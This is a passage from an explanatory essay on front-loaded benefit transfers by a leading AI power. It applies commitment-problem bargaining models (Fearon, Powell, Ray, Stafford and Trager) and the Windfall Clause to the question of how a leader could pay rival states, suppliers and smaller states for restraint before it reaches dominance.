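# Paying partners before dominance: front-loaded benefit transfers by a leading AI power

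## What paying early means

Advanced AI may bring great wealth and power to the few countries and companies that build it. Researchers and governments have proposed many ways to share those gains, and some of the best-known begin only after the gains arrive. In a front-loaded benefit transfer, the leading AI power instead pays others now, while they can still slow it down or harm it, in return for something it wants from them.

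Suppose the United States is ahead in a race to build the most powerful AI systems and wants another country to stay out. It could promise that country a tenth of all the wealth that AI brings once the race is over, or it could hand over $50 billion this year. The tenth may be worth a hundred times more on paper, but the country would have to hold back now and collect later, from a state that by then nobody could force to pay.

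The *leader* is the state, or the company under a state's jurisdiction, that is ahead in AI. A *partner* is anyone else whose restraint, supplies or consent the leader wants, including its chief rival. *Dominance*, also called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature, is a position in which others can no longer stop or punish the leader. *Leverage* is what a partner can still do to hurt or slow the leader, such as racing, withholding chips or siding with a rival.

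Dominance therefore ends every partner's leverage, so nobody can enforce a promise to share wealth afterward. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can prevent that. A builder who hands over a house before being paid faces a similar risk, but the builder can go to court. Even if the leader's present government is sincere, the partner must still guess who will govern in ten years and what they will want.

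All this is bargaining, which differs from the moral case for sharing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did not directly contribute to it. In a bargain, a partner's share depends on what it could do if it refused, so a poor country with no chip factories and no AI programme may have a strong moral claim and still receive nothing.

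### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) describes one deferred promise in some detail. It proposed that AI firms bind themselves, before any of them has a serious prospect of extreme profits, to donate a large part of any they later earn. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) published a fuller report under the same title.

What a firm owes depends on its annual profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. In the illustrative schedule, a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the slice between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the slice between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. A firm with profits equal to 2 percent of world output would owe (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. A firm earning $5 trillion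 in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion that year. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1 percent band, and they found no firm in history that would have reached the 20 percent band.

The pledge is cheap to sign because its trigger is so remote. The 2019 paper put a firm's chance of such profits by 2060 at 1 percent, discounted later payments at 10 percent a year, and estimated the pledge's present cost at about $650 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave roughly $414 million (both figures are in 2010 dollars). This low cost is also why O'Keefe and colleagues think American company law permits the pledge, since courts judge directors by the expected cost at the time of the decision. But a pledge with an expected cost of $650 million will not persuade a partner state to show much restraint,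 and a firm that expects the windfall will be less willing to sign.

The clause could also be hard to enforce. A firm that owed money under it would by definition be one of the most powerful actors in the world, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. It might defeat every lawsuit, find unforeseen loopholes, or bribe and threaten lawmakers, judges and witnesses. The defences they suggest include courts with wide reach, an ownership stake for the recipients, and access for the recipients to any AI that would give the firm an edge in litigation. They concede that one contract cannot settle whether the rule of law survives such a technology.

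The pledge could also fail well short of dominance. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of how English courts would treat a breach, compares two options for a firm on the verge of the windfall. The firm can pay 10 percent of its later profits for certain, or it can break the contract and run some risk of paying at most that much, plus legal fees. Unless the risk is very high, breaking the contract is cheaper. A judge who thought the windfall "remote speculation" would award nothing for its loss, and courts are reluctant to order a firm to carry out a promise of money because they regard damages as an adequate substitute. A promise of shares may do better, since English courts treat some company shares as unique and so may order a firm to hand them over. The author wanted an experienced barrister to check the analysis, so the legal detail is provisional.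 But the comparison of the two options holds wherever enforcement is doubtful, unless the damage to the firm's reputation is very large.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which firms race to build transformative AI and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. A pledge to donate part of the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms take fewer safety risks. Firms that sign before anyone has pulled ahead rarely want to withdraw once they learn each other's capabilities. This is reassuring about withdrawal during the race but not after it, since the model assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues repeat the worry that a winner might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings, but hope that the gains from a working clause will lead firms to find credible ways of binding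 themselves.

A state that breaks a promise to another state usually can't be taken to court. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that international commitments often lack strong enforcement and that poorer countries can judge new promises by how earlier ones were kept. In 2023, only five of 31 mostly rich OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid.

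OpenAI has already rewritten one promise of this kind. It had capped its investors' returns, at a hundred times the stake for the earliest of them, and promised everything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. Dennis and colleagues noted that, by early 2025, reporting suggested the company wanted to drop this model to attract investors. It reorganised its ownership in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Taylor (2025), put the nonprofit's new shareholding at about $130 billion and presented it as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as people across most tasks. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the stake is 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the company's value reaches a set milestone, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that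 a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half. The nonprofit thus gave up a distant and possibly enormous share of profits for something it holds today. The case is an imperfect precedent for bargaining between states, because the nonprofit controls the company and the two were never independent parties.

### Four things a leader can hand over

What a partner receives matters as well as when it arrives. A leader can offer wealth, claims, access or capability, which differ in whether the partner would still hold them if the leader changed its mind.

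**Wealth** means money, goods, debt relief or property. It makes the partner richer without directly making it better at building AI. The partner keeps it once the leader has delivered it, but how securely depends on where it is. A leader can freeze a balance in one of its own banks far more easily than it can take back a power station on the partner's soil.

A **claim** is a legal title to future income, such as shares in an AI company. The partner keeps the title, but its worth depends on the leader's courts and on what the company does next. O'Keefe and colleagues considered paying the windfall in non-voting shares. They also pointed out that the firm could keep raising capital by issuing new preferred shares with a superior right to the windfall. They saw this as an advantage because it keeps the firm competitive, but a partner would see it as a way for the firm to shrink the partner's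 stake.

**Access** is use of an AI system that the leader still runs, either through an ordinary account or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the partner's own software send requests to the model. Access fails the test outright, and accepting it can leave the partner worse off than before. Dennis and colleagues describe a scenario in which a country comes to rely on foreign AI for its public services and economic growth, and the provider then threatens to cut it off unless it adopts some policy.

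**Capability** means chips, know-how or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it without the developer. The partner keeps these, and it can copy weights at almost no cost. But advanced chips do little for a country without the engineers, data and electricity to use them. Developers may also one day build controls into the chips, though Dennis and colleagues say the idea needs much more research. A chip that the leader could disable remotely would count as access rather than capability, even if the partner held it.

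GovAI sorts the same benefits into three categories: the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and profits. These categories follow the stages of production, which suits a discussion of economic development, but they are too coarse for a bargain because each mixes benefits the partner keeps with benefits it can lose.

| GovAI category | Example | Kind of transfer | Does the partner still hold it? |
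|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Delivered chips, training methods | Capability | Yes |
| Resources | Credits for cloud computing | Access, in effect | No |
| Access | Accounts and APIs | Access | No |
| Access | Models with downloadable weights | Capability | Yes |
| Profits | Cash | Wealth | Yes, once delivered |
| Profits | Shares in AI companies | Claim | In part |
| Profits | A Windfall Clause pledge | None yet: a deferred promise | There is nothing to hold |

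A transfer is payment only if the partner would not otherwise have had the benefit. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded Llama 2, a free model from the American company Meta, so offering a similar model would have been worth little. They also describe a shabbier tactic, in which a leading state imposes new controls on technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to ease them in exchange for an agreement, so that the partner gives something up and gets back roughly what it had.

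### Trust in both directions

The leader also has doubts, because the partner may race anyway once it has the $50 billion, perhaps with the help of the money. The leader can stop paying and the partner can stop holding back, and no court can make either of them keep the deal.

This makes the test of possession awkward for the leader, because wealth that the partner would keep if the leader broke its word is also wealth it would keep if it cheated. The leader can switch off access, by contrast, if the partner cheats, which reassures the leader and alarms the partner for the same reason. Capability is the hardest to give, because the partner cannot easily lose it and it directly improves the partner's chances in the race it has agreed to leave, whereas money improves them only indirectly.

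If the leader pays in instalments, a little for every few months of the partner's restraint, each side risks only one instalment at a time. This works only while both sides can still respond to a breach. Shortly before dominance, the partner is about to lose its leverage, so it will soon be unable to enforce any payment the leader still owes. By then, the partner must already have received enough to make staying out worthwhile.

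The leader also needs a way to see whether the partner is holding back. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' computing jobs to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. That would cover machines run by the leader's own companies, but for a data centre the partner owns, the leader would need inspectors or some technical means of checking from outside. A willingness to pay for restraint also gives states that expect such payments a reason to start racing.

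### Rivals, suppliers and smaller states

The leader wants restraint from a rival, which means asking it to give up a chance of winning, a greater sacrifice than it asks of any other partner. The rival's leverage lies largely in its own AI programme, so it has little to bargain with once it falls far enough behind. A rival therefore has the most reason to insist on benefits it can keep, but it is also the partner to whom a leader is least willing to give chips or model weights. Dennis and colleagues expect that an extremely dominant United States might still share some benefits with competitors, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. This sharing would come after dominance, so it is subject to the same doubts as any other sharing at that stage.

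Suppliers need not be in the race themselves. The Dutch firm ASML dominates the market for machines that print advanced chips, and the United States has had to coordinate its chip policy with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The leader wants such partners to keep selling to it and to refuse its rivals, which mostly means they lose sales. They have leverage as long as the leader cannot make what they supply. Trust is less of an obstacle than with a rival, because the leader can compensate suppliers for lost sales each year, and they can resume selling to its rivals if the money stops. Trust would become a bigger obstacle if AI began to help the leader replace its suppliers.

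The leader wants consent from smaller states, which means adopting its safety standards, helping to keep dangerous models from spreading, supporting it diplomatically and keeping their markets open to its companies. Most of these states have little leverage alone. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, look for leverage in a country's place in the supply chain and the size of its market. Their example is India, which they describe as the largest open market for the technology giants and, at the time, OpenAI's second largest. They also warn that "sharing" can amount to dependency, which is a fair description of access on the provider's terms.

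Competition between the leading powers gives smaller states some bargaining power, because they can turn from one to the other. In 2023 China named "shared benefits" as a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative, with support for AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries.

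## How large an early payment must be

An early payment is large enough when the partner does at least as well by accepting it as by using its leverage. Political scientists studied this comparison for wars between states long before anyone applied it to AI, and found cases in which a state could hand over everything it has today and still offer too little.

### When everything is too little

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful division should always exist that both sides prefer to fighting. One of Fearon's answers concerns a state that is growing stronger. In his model, two states divide something valuable in every period, forever. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war decides every later division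 alone. The rising state would win a war today with probability p1, and from the next period on with a higher probability p2.

Once it is stronger, the rising state will demand as much as the declining state will put up with. Because of the commitment problem, it cannot bind itself to demand less. The most it can do beforehand is to ask for nothing in the first period and let the other side have the whole. The declining state attacks anyway if

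d × p2 − p1 > C × (1 − d)²

Here d is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of wealth next period, and C is the declining state's cost of war. If d is 0.9 and a war would cost one period's wealth, the declining state will attack when the rising state's chance of winning is set to rise from 70 to 80 percent, since 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.70 is 0.02, which is more than 0.01.

A declining state may attack even when neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other. It does so because it fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept" later. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. He doubts that German fear alone produced the war, but thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk one. His condition is therefore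 better read as a source of danger than as a prediction of war.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) states the argument in a form that does not depend on war. Each party can use its power, at a cost, to "lock in" an expected share of all future benefits. Powell's examples include coups and civil wars. An AI race fits this description if a country that races can expect to get some share of those benefits, and if racing wastes part of them.

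Let the value to be divided in each period be 1, and let B be the value of all periods together, which is 1 ÷ (1 − d). The leader is the party whose power is rising, and it can hand over at most 1 now. For later periods, the partner will believe only in what the leader could not take for itself by force. The partner therefore resists if

what the partner can lock in now > 1 + d × (B − what the leader can lock in next period)

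The deal therefore fails when the leader's power grows within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fixed share of everything to come, so the loss still matters however patient the parties are. If that share is a tenth and both sides are very patient, a shift of about 11 percentage points in one period is enough to make the deal fail.

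A made-up example shows how much the speed of the shift matters. Let d be 0.9, so that B is 10, and let resistance destroy a tenth of that, leaving 9 for the winner. A partner with a 30 percent chance of winning can lock in 2.7 by resisting. If its chance drops to 5 percent within a single year, the leader can then lock in 95 percent of 9, or 8.55, so the partner won't believe any promise of more than the remaining 1.45. Even if the leader hands over the whole first year's wealth, that plus the discounted 1.45 is worth about 2.3, which is less than 2.7, so the partner resists.

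If the partner's chance instead falls by five points a year for five years, a deal exists, although it is expensive. The partner needs 67.5 percent of the wealth in the first year, 63 percent in the second, and so on down to 49.5 percent in the fifth. After that, 4.5 percent a year is enough. The partner ends up just as weak as in the previous case, but the leader has five years to pay. The payments are largest at the start because each one makes up for the leverage the partner is about to lose.

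### Growth raises the price

Fearon and Powell keep the wealth in dispute the same size in every period. Advanced AI might make it many times larger, and the increase would arrive after the partner had lost its leverage. A simplified version with two periods, meant only as an illustration, brings this into the calculation. Present output is 1 and later output is V. If the partner resists now, it wins everything with chance q and bears a cost c. After dominance its chance falls to q′, and it can expect a share of later output in proportion. It accepts an early payment x if

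x + d × q′ × V ≥ q × (1 + d × V) − c

The left side is the payment plus what the partner can still expect later, and the right side is what the partner would gain by resisting. The payment x cannot be more than 1, since the leader cannot deliver output that does not exist yet.

Suppose a partner has q = 0.3, q′ = 0.05 and c = 0.1, and d is again 0.9. If output does not grow, V is 1. Resisting is then worth 0.3 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 0.47, and the partner can expect 0.045 later in any case, so the early payment must cover the difference of 0.425. If V is 5, resisting is worth 1.55 and the later share 0.225, so the payment must be 1.325, which exceeds the 1 available. Above a V of about 3.6, no early payment is enough by itself.

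| Partner | Payment if V = 1 | Payment if V = 5 | Largest V that early payment can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.425 | 1.325 | 3.6 |
| Resisting costs three times as much (c = 0.3) | 0.225 | 1.125 | 4.4 |
| Keeps more power after dominance (q′ = 0.2) | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8.9 |
| Has a smaller chance to begin with (q = 0.1) | 0.045 | 0.225 | 22 |

V covers all later output, so it can be high without an economic boom. With constant yearly output and a d of 0.9, all output from the second year on is worth ten years' output at the start of that year. The length of the first period therefore matters a great deal. A leader can pay out of a decade's output if the partner's leverage will last another decade, but only out of one year's output if it reaches dominance in a year.

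The leader might try to borrow against its future wealth to fund an early payment. Loans from its own citizens would only change who gives up resources today. Foreign loans would increase what it can transfer, but foreign lenders have the same reason as the partner to doubt that a dominant state would keep its promises.

The sums in the table apply to a rival, which has some chance of winning the whole prize. A supplier gives up only sales, so an early payment can more easily match what it would gain by refusing. Three rivals, each with a third of the original partner's chances and costs, would together ask for the same 0.425 or 1.325 as that partner. If the leader buys off two of them, the last may face less competition and raise its price.

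The leader can also reduce the early payment by helping the partner keep more of its leverage. In the table, raising q′ from 0.05 to 0.2 halves the payment when V is 5. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. He reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since states that gained territory were expected to let others make gains of their own. He adds that a declining state would have no need to fight now if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting harsher terms.

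Fearon and Powell examine disputes over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a state that concedes land strengthens its opponent and can expect further demands. Fearon later showed, in work that Powell discusses, that bargaining can still succeed if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. In Powell's version, it breaks down if a single concession shifts the odds of winning by a large enough amount, again about 11 points when fighting destroys a tenth of what is at stake and the states are patient. Technology can also shift these odds, so a leader that transfers it to partners has a reason to do so in small steps.

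### Hidden strength and divided governments

All these sums assume that the leader knows the partner's chance of winning, which the partner has a reason to exaggerate. When V is 1, a partner whose real chance is 0.3 can raise its price from 0.425 to 0.615 by persuading the leader that the chance is 0.4.

A partner may exaggerate its strength, but one that really is strong may also be unable to prove it. Fearon describes how Russia refused to make serious concessions to Japan in 1903 because its leaders were almost certain they would win a war. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even, and Japanese intelligence gave him a better picture of both armies than the Russians had. Japan could not announce this, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it. A state with a strong and secret AI programme would be in much the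 same position. Powell explains that when a state in the leader's place makes a higher offer, the offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the state with less if it is. The state's best offer usually carries some risk of refusal.

A partner state also has competing groups within it. Powell considers a government that must share the state's wealth with an opposition and may lose office if it settles. Suppose again that the state has a 30 percent chance of winning and that fighting destroys a tenth of the value. The country as a whole would then accept 27 percent of what is at stake. But suppose the opposition gets at least a fifth of whatever the state has, and the government expects a 90 percent chance of keeping power if it fights and wins, but only a 60 percent chance if it settles. By Powell's formula, the government will then accept no less than about 36 percent. A leading power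 dealing with such a government has to pay more than the country as a whole could expect to gain by fighting, or pay in a form that helps the government stay in office.

### Partners that care less about each further unit

The early payment can be smaller if the partner values ten times the wealth less than ten times as highly. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Whichever reaches dominance ends up with 10,000, and the other falls to 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. A country whose chance of winning is p then values the race the same as having 10^(4p) units for certain.

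At even odds, that comes to 100 units. A country that valued every unit equally would want 5,000 to give up the same gamble, so logarithmic utility cuts the required payment by a factor of fifty. But the leader has only 10 units, so it can't make even the smaller payment.

The table extends Forethought's example to show how far the 10 units would go, assuming the partner can be sure of keeping both its own wealth and the gift.

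| Partner's chance of winning | Certain wealth it would accept instead | Payment needed on top of its own 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6.3 | None |
| 30 percent | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| 40 percent | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| 50 percent | 100 | 90 |

If the leader hands over all 10 of its units, the partner has 20, which is enough to make it hold back only if its chance of winning is below about 32.5 percent. A partner with a 25 percent chance would hold back without any payment, provided it was certain to keep its own 10 units. Giving away the leader's entire wealth therefore raises the threshold by only seven or eight percentage points. The security of the partner's holdings matters more than the size of the payment. If a dominant leader would take the partner's original 10 units and only the payment was safe, the threshold would be about 26 percent.

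The results also depend heavily on how bad losing is. If the loser kept 0.01 units instead of 1, racing at even odds would be worth only 10 units to the partner, which is what it already has. A government that sees defeat as close to extinction may therefore agree to stay out for a small payment. But it will want strong proof that staying out does not lead to the same outcome.

Forethought uses these figures to argue for a different kind of early deal, in which both powers agree now to divide the 10,000 units later. At even odds each needs a guarantee of only 100, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. The surplus shrinks to about 6,000 if one side's chance rises to 90 percent, and to 879 at 99 percent. Neither side can predict which way the odds will move, and a move away from even odds destroys more surplus than an equal move toward them creates, so waiting shrinks the surplus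 on average. The side that is ahead has some reason to hold out, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

An agreement signed early is still only a promise to pay later, because the 10,000 units do not exist on the day of signing. Forethought accepts that the stronger power might break that promise. The suggested remedies would keep each side able to hurt the other for longer. The two powers could grow at the same pace so that neither pulls far ahead, or each could install AI systems that punish violations, even by its own side. They could also build a joint force to police the agreement. Forethought is more hopeful than not, but warns that a power might gather the decisive technology in secret, and that outsiders may be unable to check what an AI enforcer really does. An early payment needs none of these safeguards, but it can draw only on the wealth that exists today.

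### Who should be rewarded first

A leader and a partner may also deal with each other over many years. Economists call such an arrangement self-enforcing when each side keeps its promises only because breaking them would mean losing future gains. The order of the rewards then depends on which side is more tempted to cheat.

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, by Thomas and Worrall, studies a company that invests in a country whose government can seize the investment. The government cannot commit itself not to do so, but it holds back because it hopes for more investment, so the deal has to keep offering it future benefits. The published version (1994) finds that the company's expected future returns decline over time as the balance shifts in the government's favor.

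*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) proves a much more general result. In its model, a principal always honours the current agreement but may decline to make the next one, while an agent can renege at any time. Every efficient self-enforcing series of agreements must end up, after a finite number of periods, in the arrangement that is best for the agent.

In Ray's example of a lender and a borrower who might refuse to repay, early loans are small and the borrower hands over everything they produce. The loans then grow, and in the end the borrower keeps the whole surplus while the lender only breaks even. Delaying the borrower's reward gives them a reason to keep repaying in the meantime, which makes larger loans possible.

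| Work | Party whose temptation drives the result | Party that gains first |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Rising state | Declining state |
| Powell | Party gaining power | Party losing power |
| Thomas and Worrall | Host government | Investing company |
| Ray | Agent, such as a borrower | Principal, such as a lender |

In an AI bargain, the leader is in the same position as the rising state, the host government and the borrower, so the partner should gain first. The leader can wait because dominance is itself a large reward that comes at the end.

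If the partner might take the money and race anyway, the roles are reversed, and the partner needs something to look forward to. *Dynamic Relational Contracts Under Complete Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2014) analyses relationships in which both sides make costly investments and either can grab part of the joint benefit. That is closer to the position of two AI rivals that cannot trust each other.

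Ray's result is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. First, the agent in his model always loses something by reneging, whereas a dominant leader might lose nothing. In the lending example, no loan is possible if the borrower would do well enough after defaulting. Second, as Ray points out, the pattern disappears if the parties bargain afresh in every period with the same relative strength. In an AI bargain, relative strength would even shift toward the leader. His theory therefore supports paying the partner early, in the years before dominance, but gives the partner no reason to count on anything afterward.

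### Whether payment proves good intentions

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give a reason to doubt that a generous payment would also show that a leader means well. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use dominance to threaten their survival. One method they examine is a sunk cost, which a state bears at once and cannot recover whatever it does later. They do not discuss payments to partners, but a front-loaded transfer fits the definition.

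In the model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader chooses how much to spend, and the adversary sees the amount and decides whether to start a conflict. If it does not, the leader reaches dominance. Suppose a conflict would cost the leader 10, and exploiting its dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader will spend up to 10 to avoid the conflict. An aggressive leader will spend up to 110, because it would also gain the 100.

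A costly signal usually works because a sincere party will give up more to send it than an impostor will. Before dominance, however, an insincere leader will pay more than a sincere one, so an adversary learns nothing from a large payment about which kind of leader it faces.

A transfer, unlike wealth that the leader burns, leaves the partner with money. Patell and Guest argue that an adversary will hold back only if the chance that the leader turns on it is no greater than its cost of conflict divided by what it would lose if that happened. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 50, the limit is 20 percent. A payment of 10 that the partner receives only if it holds back raises the limit to 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent. The partner trusts the leader no more than before, but it will accept a bigger risk. If it could keep the 10 while resisting, the limit would stay at 20 percent.

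Even a sincere leader has this problem, because its successors may want something else. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem and add that the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance gets closer. A payment can make up for some of the risk, but it cannot solve the problem.

Patell and Guest see more promise in deposits that the leader gets back by behaving well, such as assets placed in escrow with a third party that returns them only if the leader keeps its word. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. But to restrain an aggressive leader, the deposit would have to be worth as much as the gains from exploiting dominance, 100 in the example above. Sums that look enormous today may be trivial to a country with powerful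 AI, which might also take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or increasing the deposit as the economy grows.

### How doubt lowers the price

Patell and Guest regard this as the hardest case, in which adversaries are sure of what is coming. Real governments may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States is on course for it, or that Washington would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up later, and so need protection for only a few years. A partner that gave even odds to each of the three conditions would see a 12.5 percent chance of the leader using dominance against it. Because that is below the 20 percent limit in the example, the partner would hold back without any payment.

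Doubt that the partner will lose its leverage also lowers the required payment in the two-period illustration. If the partner puts the chance of losing it at only one in four, it needs about 0.48 when V is 5, instead of 1.325. Early payment then remains possible up to a V of about 14.

This discount lasts only while the partner doubts that the leader will become dominant. If a partner that had accepted 0.48 lost that doubt while it still had leverage, it would want another 0.84 to keep holding back, and the leader would have only 0.52 of its present output left.

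## A model of paying in money or in technology

A leader can pay in technology as well as in money, and the choice affects whether the payments last. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) compares the two forms of payment in a model of two states racing toward a decisive kind of AI. It finds that in some cases only technology can secure restraint, and in others only money can. The paper's precedent is the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. The paper is still a preliminary draft, and GovAI's list of its work on the subject, *International institutions and agreements*, has no later version.

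### How the race runs

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in steps that build on one another. The leader starts some number of steps ahead, and that number is the gap. Each period then runs in the same order:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 unit per period. All other costs and benefits use the same unit.
2. Chance decides whether a state that does research makes a discovery, which adds one step. Research may also cause an accident, such as a new system that damages the world economy on its first release. An accident hurts both states, whichever of them caused it.
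3. Both states learn whether the newest step has brought "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither knows beforehand how many steps this takes. Every new step at the frontier has the same chance of being the last.
4. If the race is still open, the state that is ahead chooses how much of its extra knowledge to share, from nothing to all of it.

If both states know a step, each earns half its value in every later period, but if only the leader knows it, the leader earns the full value. Handing over a step therefore halves what the leader earns from it. In every period after the race, the winner also gets a further benefit and the loser bears a loss. Neither side can change this afterward, so winning is dominance in the strictest sense.

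### The constant-gap deal

In the deal that Stafford and Trager study, only the leader does research, and it gives the partner one older step whenever it discovers a new one. Suppose the leader knows 12 steps and the partner knows 10. When the leader discovers the thirteenth, it hands over the eleventh, and the gap is 2 again.

The partner gives up its chance of arriving first, but it learns as fast on average as if it did its own research, without paying for any. It also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because the leader has already tested whatever it shares. The leader is certain to arrive first, and both states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

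The threat of a renewed race sustains the deal. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the partner does any research, both resume racing permanently, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat keeps working because the partner never falls further behind, so the partner could do as much damage by racing in the twentieth period as in the first.

The exception is the last discovery, which ends the race and which the leader keeps. The partner can accept this because it does not know when the race will end. If the end point were known, the leader would have no reason to share in the last round, and the partner might start racing before then. Stafford and Trager think this uncertainty is realistic in the near term, while nobody knows what transformative AI requires.

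### Why the gap has to be right

In the main numerical example, the discount factor d is 0.95 and a state that does research has a 0.4 chance of a discovery in each period. A step is worth 0.9 per period, and each new step at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the last. One state's research causes each side an average of 0.25 in accident damage per period. The winner gains 1 per period and the other side loses 4. With these numbers, a deal exists only when the gap is 2.

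Solving the model with the same numbers shows why. The partner compares staying in the deal with starting a race. The leader, which has just made a discovery, compares sharing a step with keeping everything and racing. The values exclude income from what each state knew at the start.

| Gap | Partner's chance of winning a race | Partner: deal or race | Leader: share or keep | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
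| 1 | 35 percent | −2.4 or 1.7 | 43.9 or 40.8 | The partner races |
| 2 | 24 percent | −2.4 or −4.7 | 43.9 or 43.1 | Deal |
| 3 | 17 percent | −2.4 or −8.2 | 43.9 or 44.4 | The leader keeps its discovery |

The partner gets little out of the deal. An income of 1 per period, starting next period, is worth 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 today. Each shared step brings the partner 0.45 per period, or 8.55 in all. It can expect about nine shared steps before a defeat that costs it 76, so the technology roughly makes up for the defeat. The partner accepts because racing from two steps behind would be worse.

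The leader's margin is also thin. At a gap of 2 it prefers sharing by only 0.8, less than the cost of one period's research, so a small error in either side's estimate of the gap or of the value of a step would be enough to prevent the deal.

If losing lowers a side's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, no gap leads to a deal. The partner would accept even when one step behind, but the leader has less to fear from being overtaken, so it prefers to keep its discovery (a payoff of 45.1, against 43.9 for sharing). Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier, because they give the leader a stronger reason to share.

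Stafford and Trager find that whether a large lead prevents a race depends on how much each step earns before transformative AI arrives. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, a partner that is far enough behind drops out on its own if a step earns less than about 0.33 per period. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, the partner would keep researching however far behind it was, but the leader would share technology to stop it because the leader wants to avoid accidents. Above 0.5, the leader would rather tolerate a distant partner's research than share its income. A deal is then possible only if the partner is close enough to threaten the leader but not so close that it would rather race, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If steps earn even more, both sides race whatever the gap between them.

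### Why regular payments can unravel

Now suppose the leader pays the partner in money to do no research, and shares no technology. Each discovery widens the gap. With the numbers above, the partner's chance of winning a race would fall from 24 percent at a gap of 2 to 8 percent at a gap of 5. The leader would then have less to fear from a race, so the most it would pay falls.

If each step earns little, the partner would at some point stop racing even without payment. An example with invented figures shows how this causes the whole arrangement to fail. Suppose the partner would give up at a gap of 5, and the leader pays at the end of each period, after both sides have seen whether the leader made a discovery.

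- **At a gap of 5**, the leader stops paying, because the partner is no longer a threat.
- **At a gap of 4**, the partner would still race. Suppose a race would cost the leader 10 and be worth 6.5 to the partner. (The leader loses more than the partner gains because racing duplicates research and causes accidents.) There is a 40 percent chance that the leader makes a discovery this period, which takes the gap to 5 and ends the payments. Otherwise the leader will pay at most 9.5 in total, now and later, since that is today's value of avoiding a race next period. The partner can therefore count on no more than 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7. This is less than 6.5, so it races.
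- **At a gap of 3**, the partner knows that the next discovery will end the payments and leave it racing from further behind. If the sums are similar, it races now.
- **At a gap of 2**, it reasons in the same way, and the leader, which can foresee all this, never starts paying.

Whether money works depends on how quickly discoveries come. If the leader's chance of a discovery were 5 percent per period instead of 40, the partner at a gap of 4 could count on up to 0.95 × 9.5, or about 9, and would hold back. Stafford and Trager also find that money fails and technology works when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. Similarly, under Powell's rule for states on the edge of war, a deal fails when power shifts too much within one period. Sharing technology slows the shift in power, so it does not depend on the leader's willingness to keep paying a partner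 that is no longer a threat.

The leader might also pay with access to its AI, an option that Stafford and Trager mention but do not analyse. Access does not bring the partner closer to building its own AI, so the gap would widen as it does with money, and the arrangement could break down in the same way.

### Why a lump sum fails too

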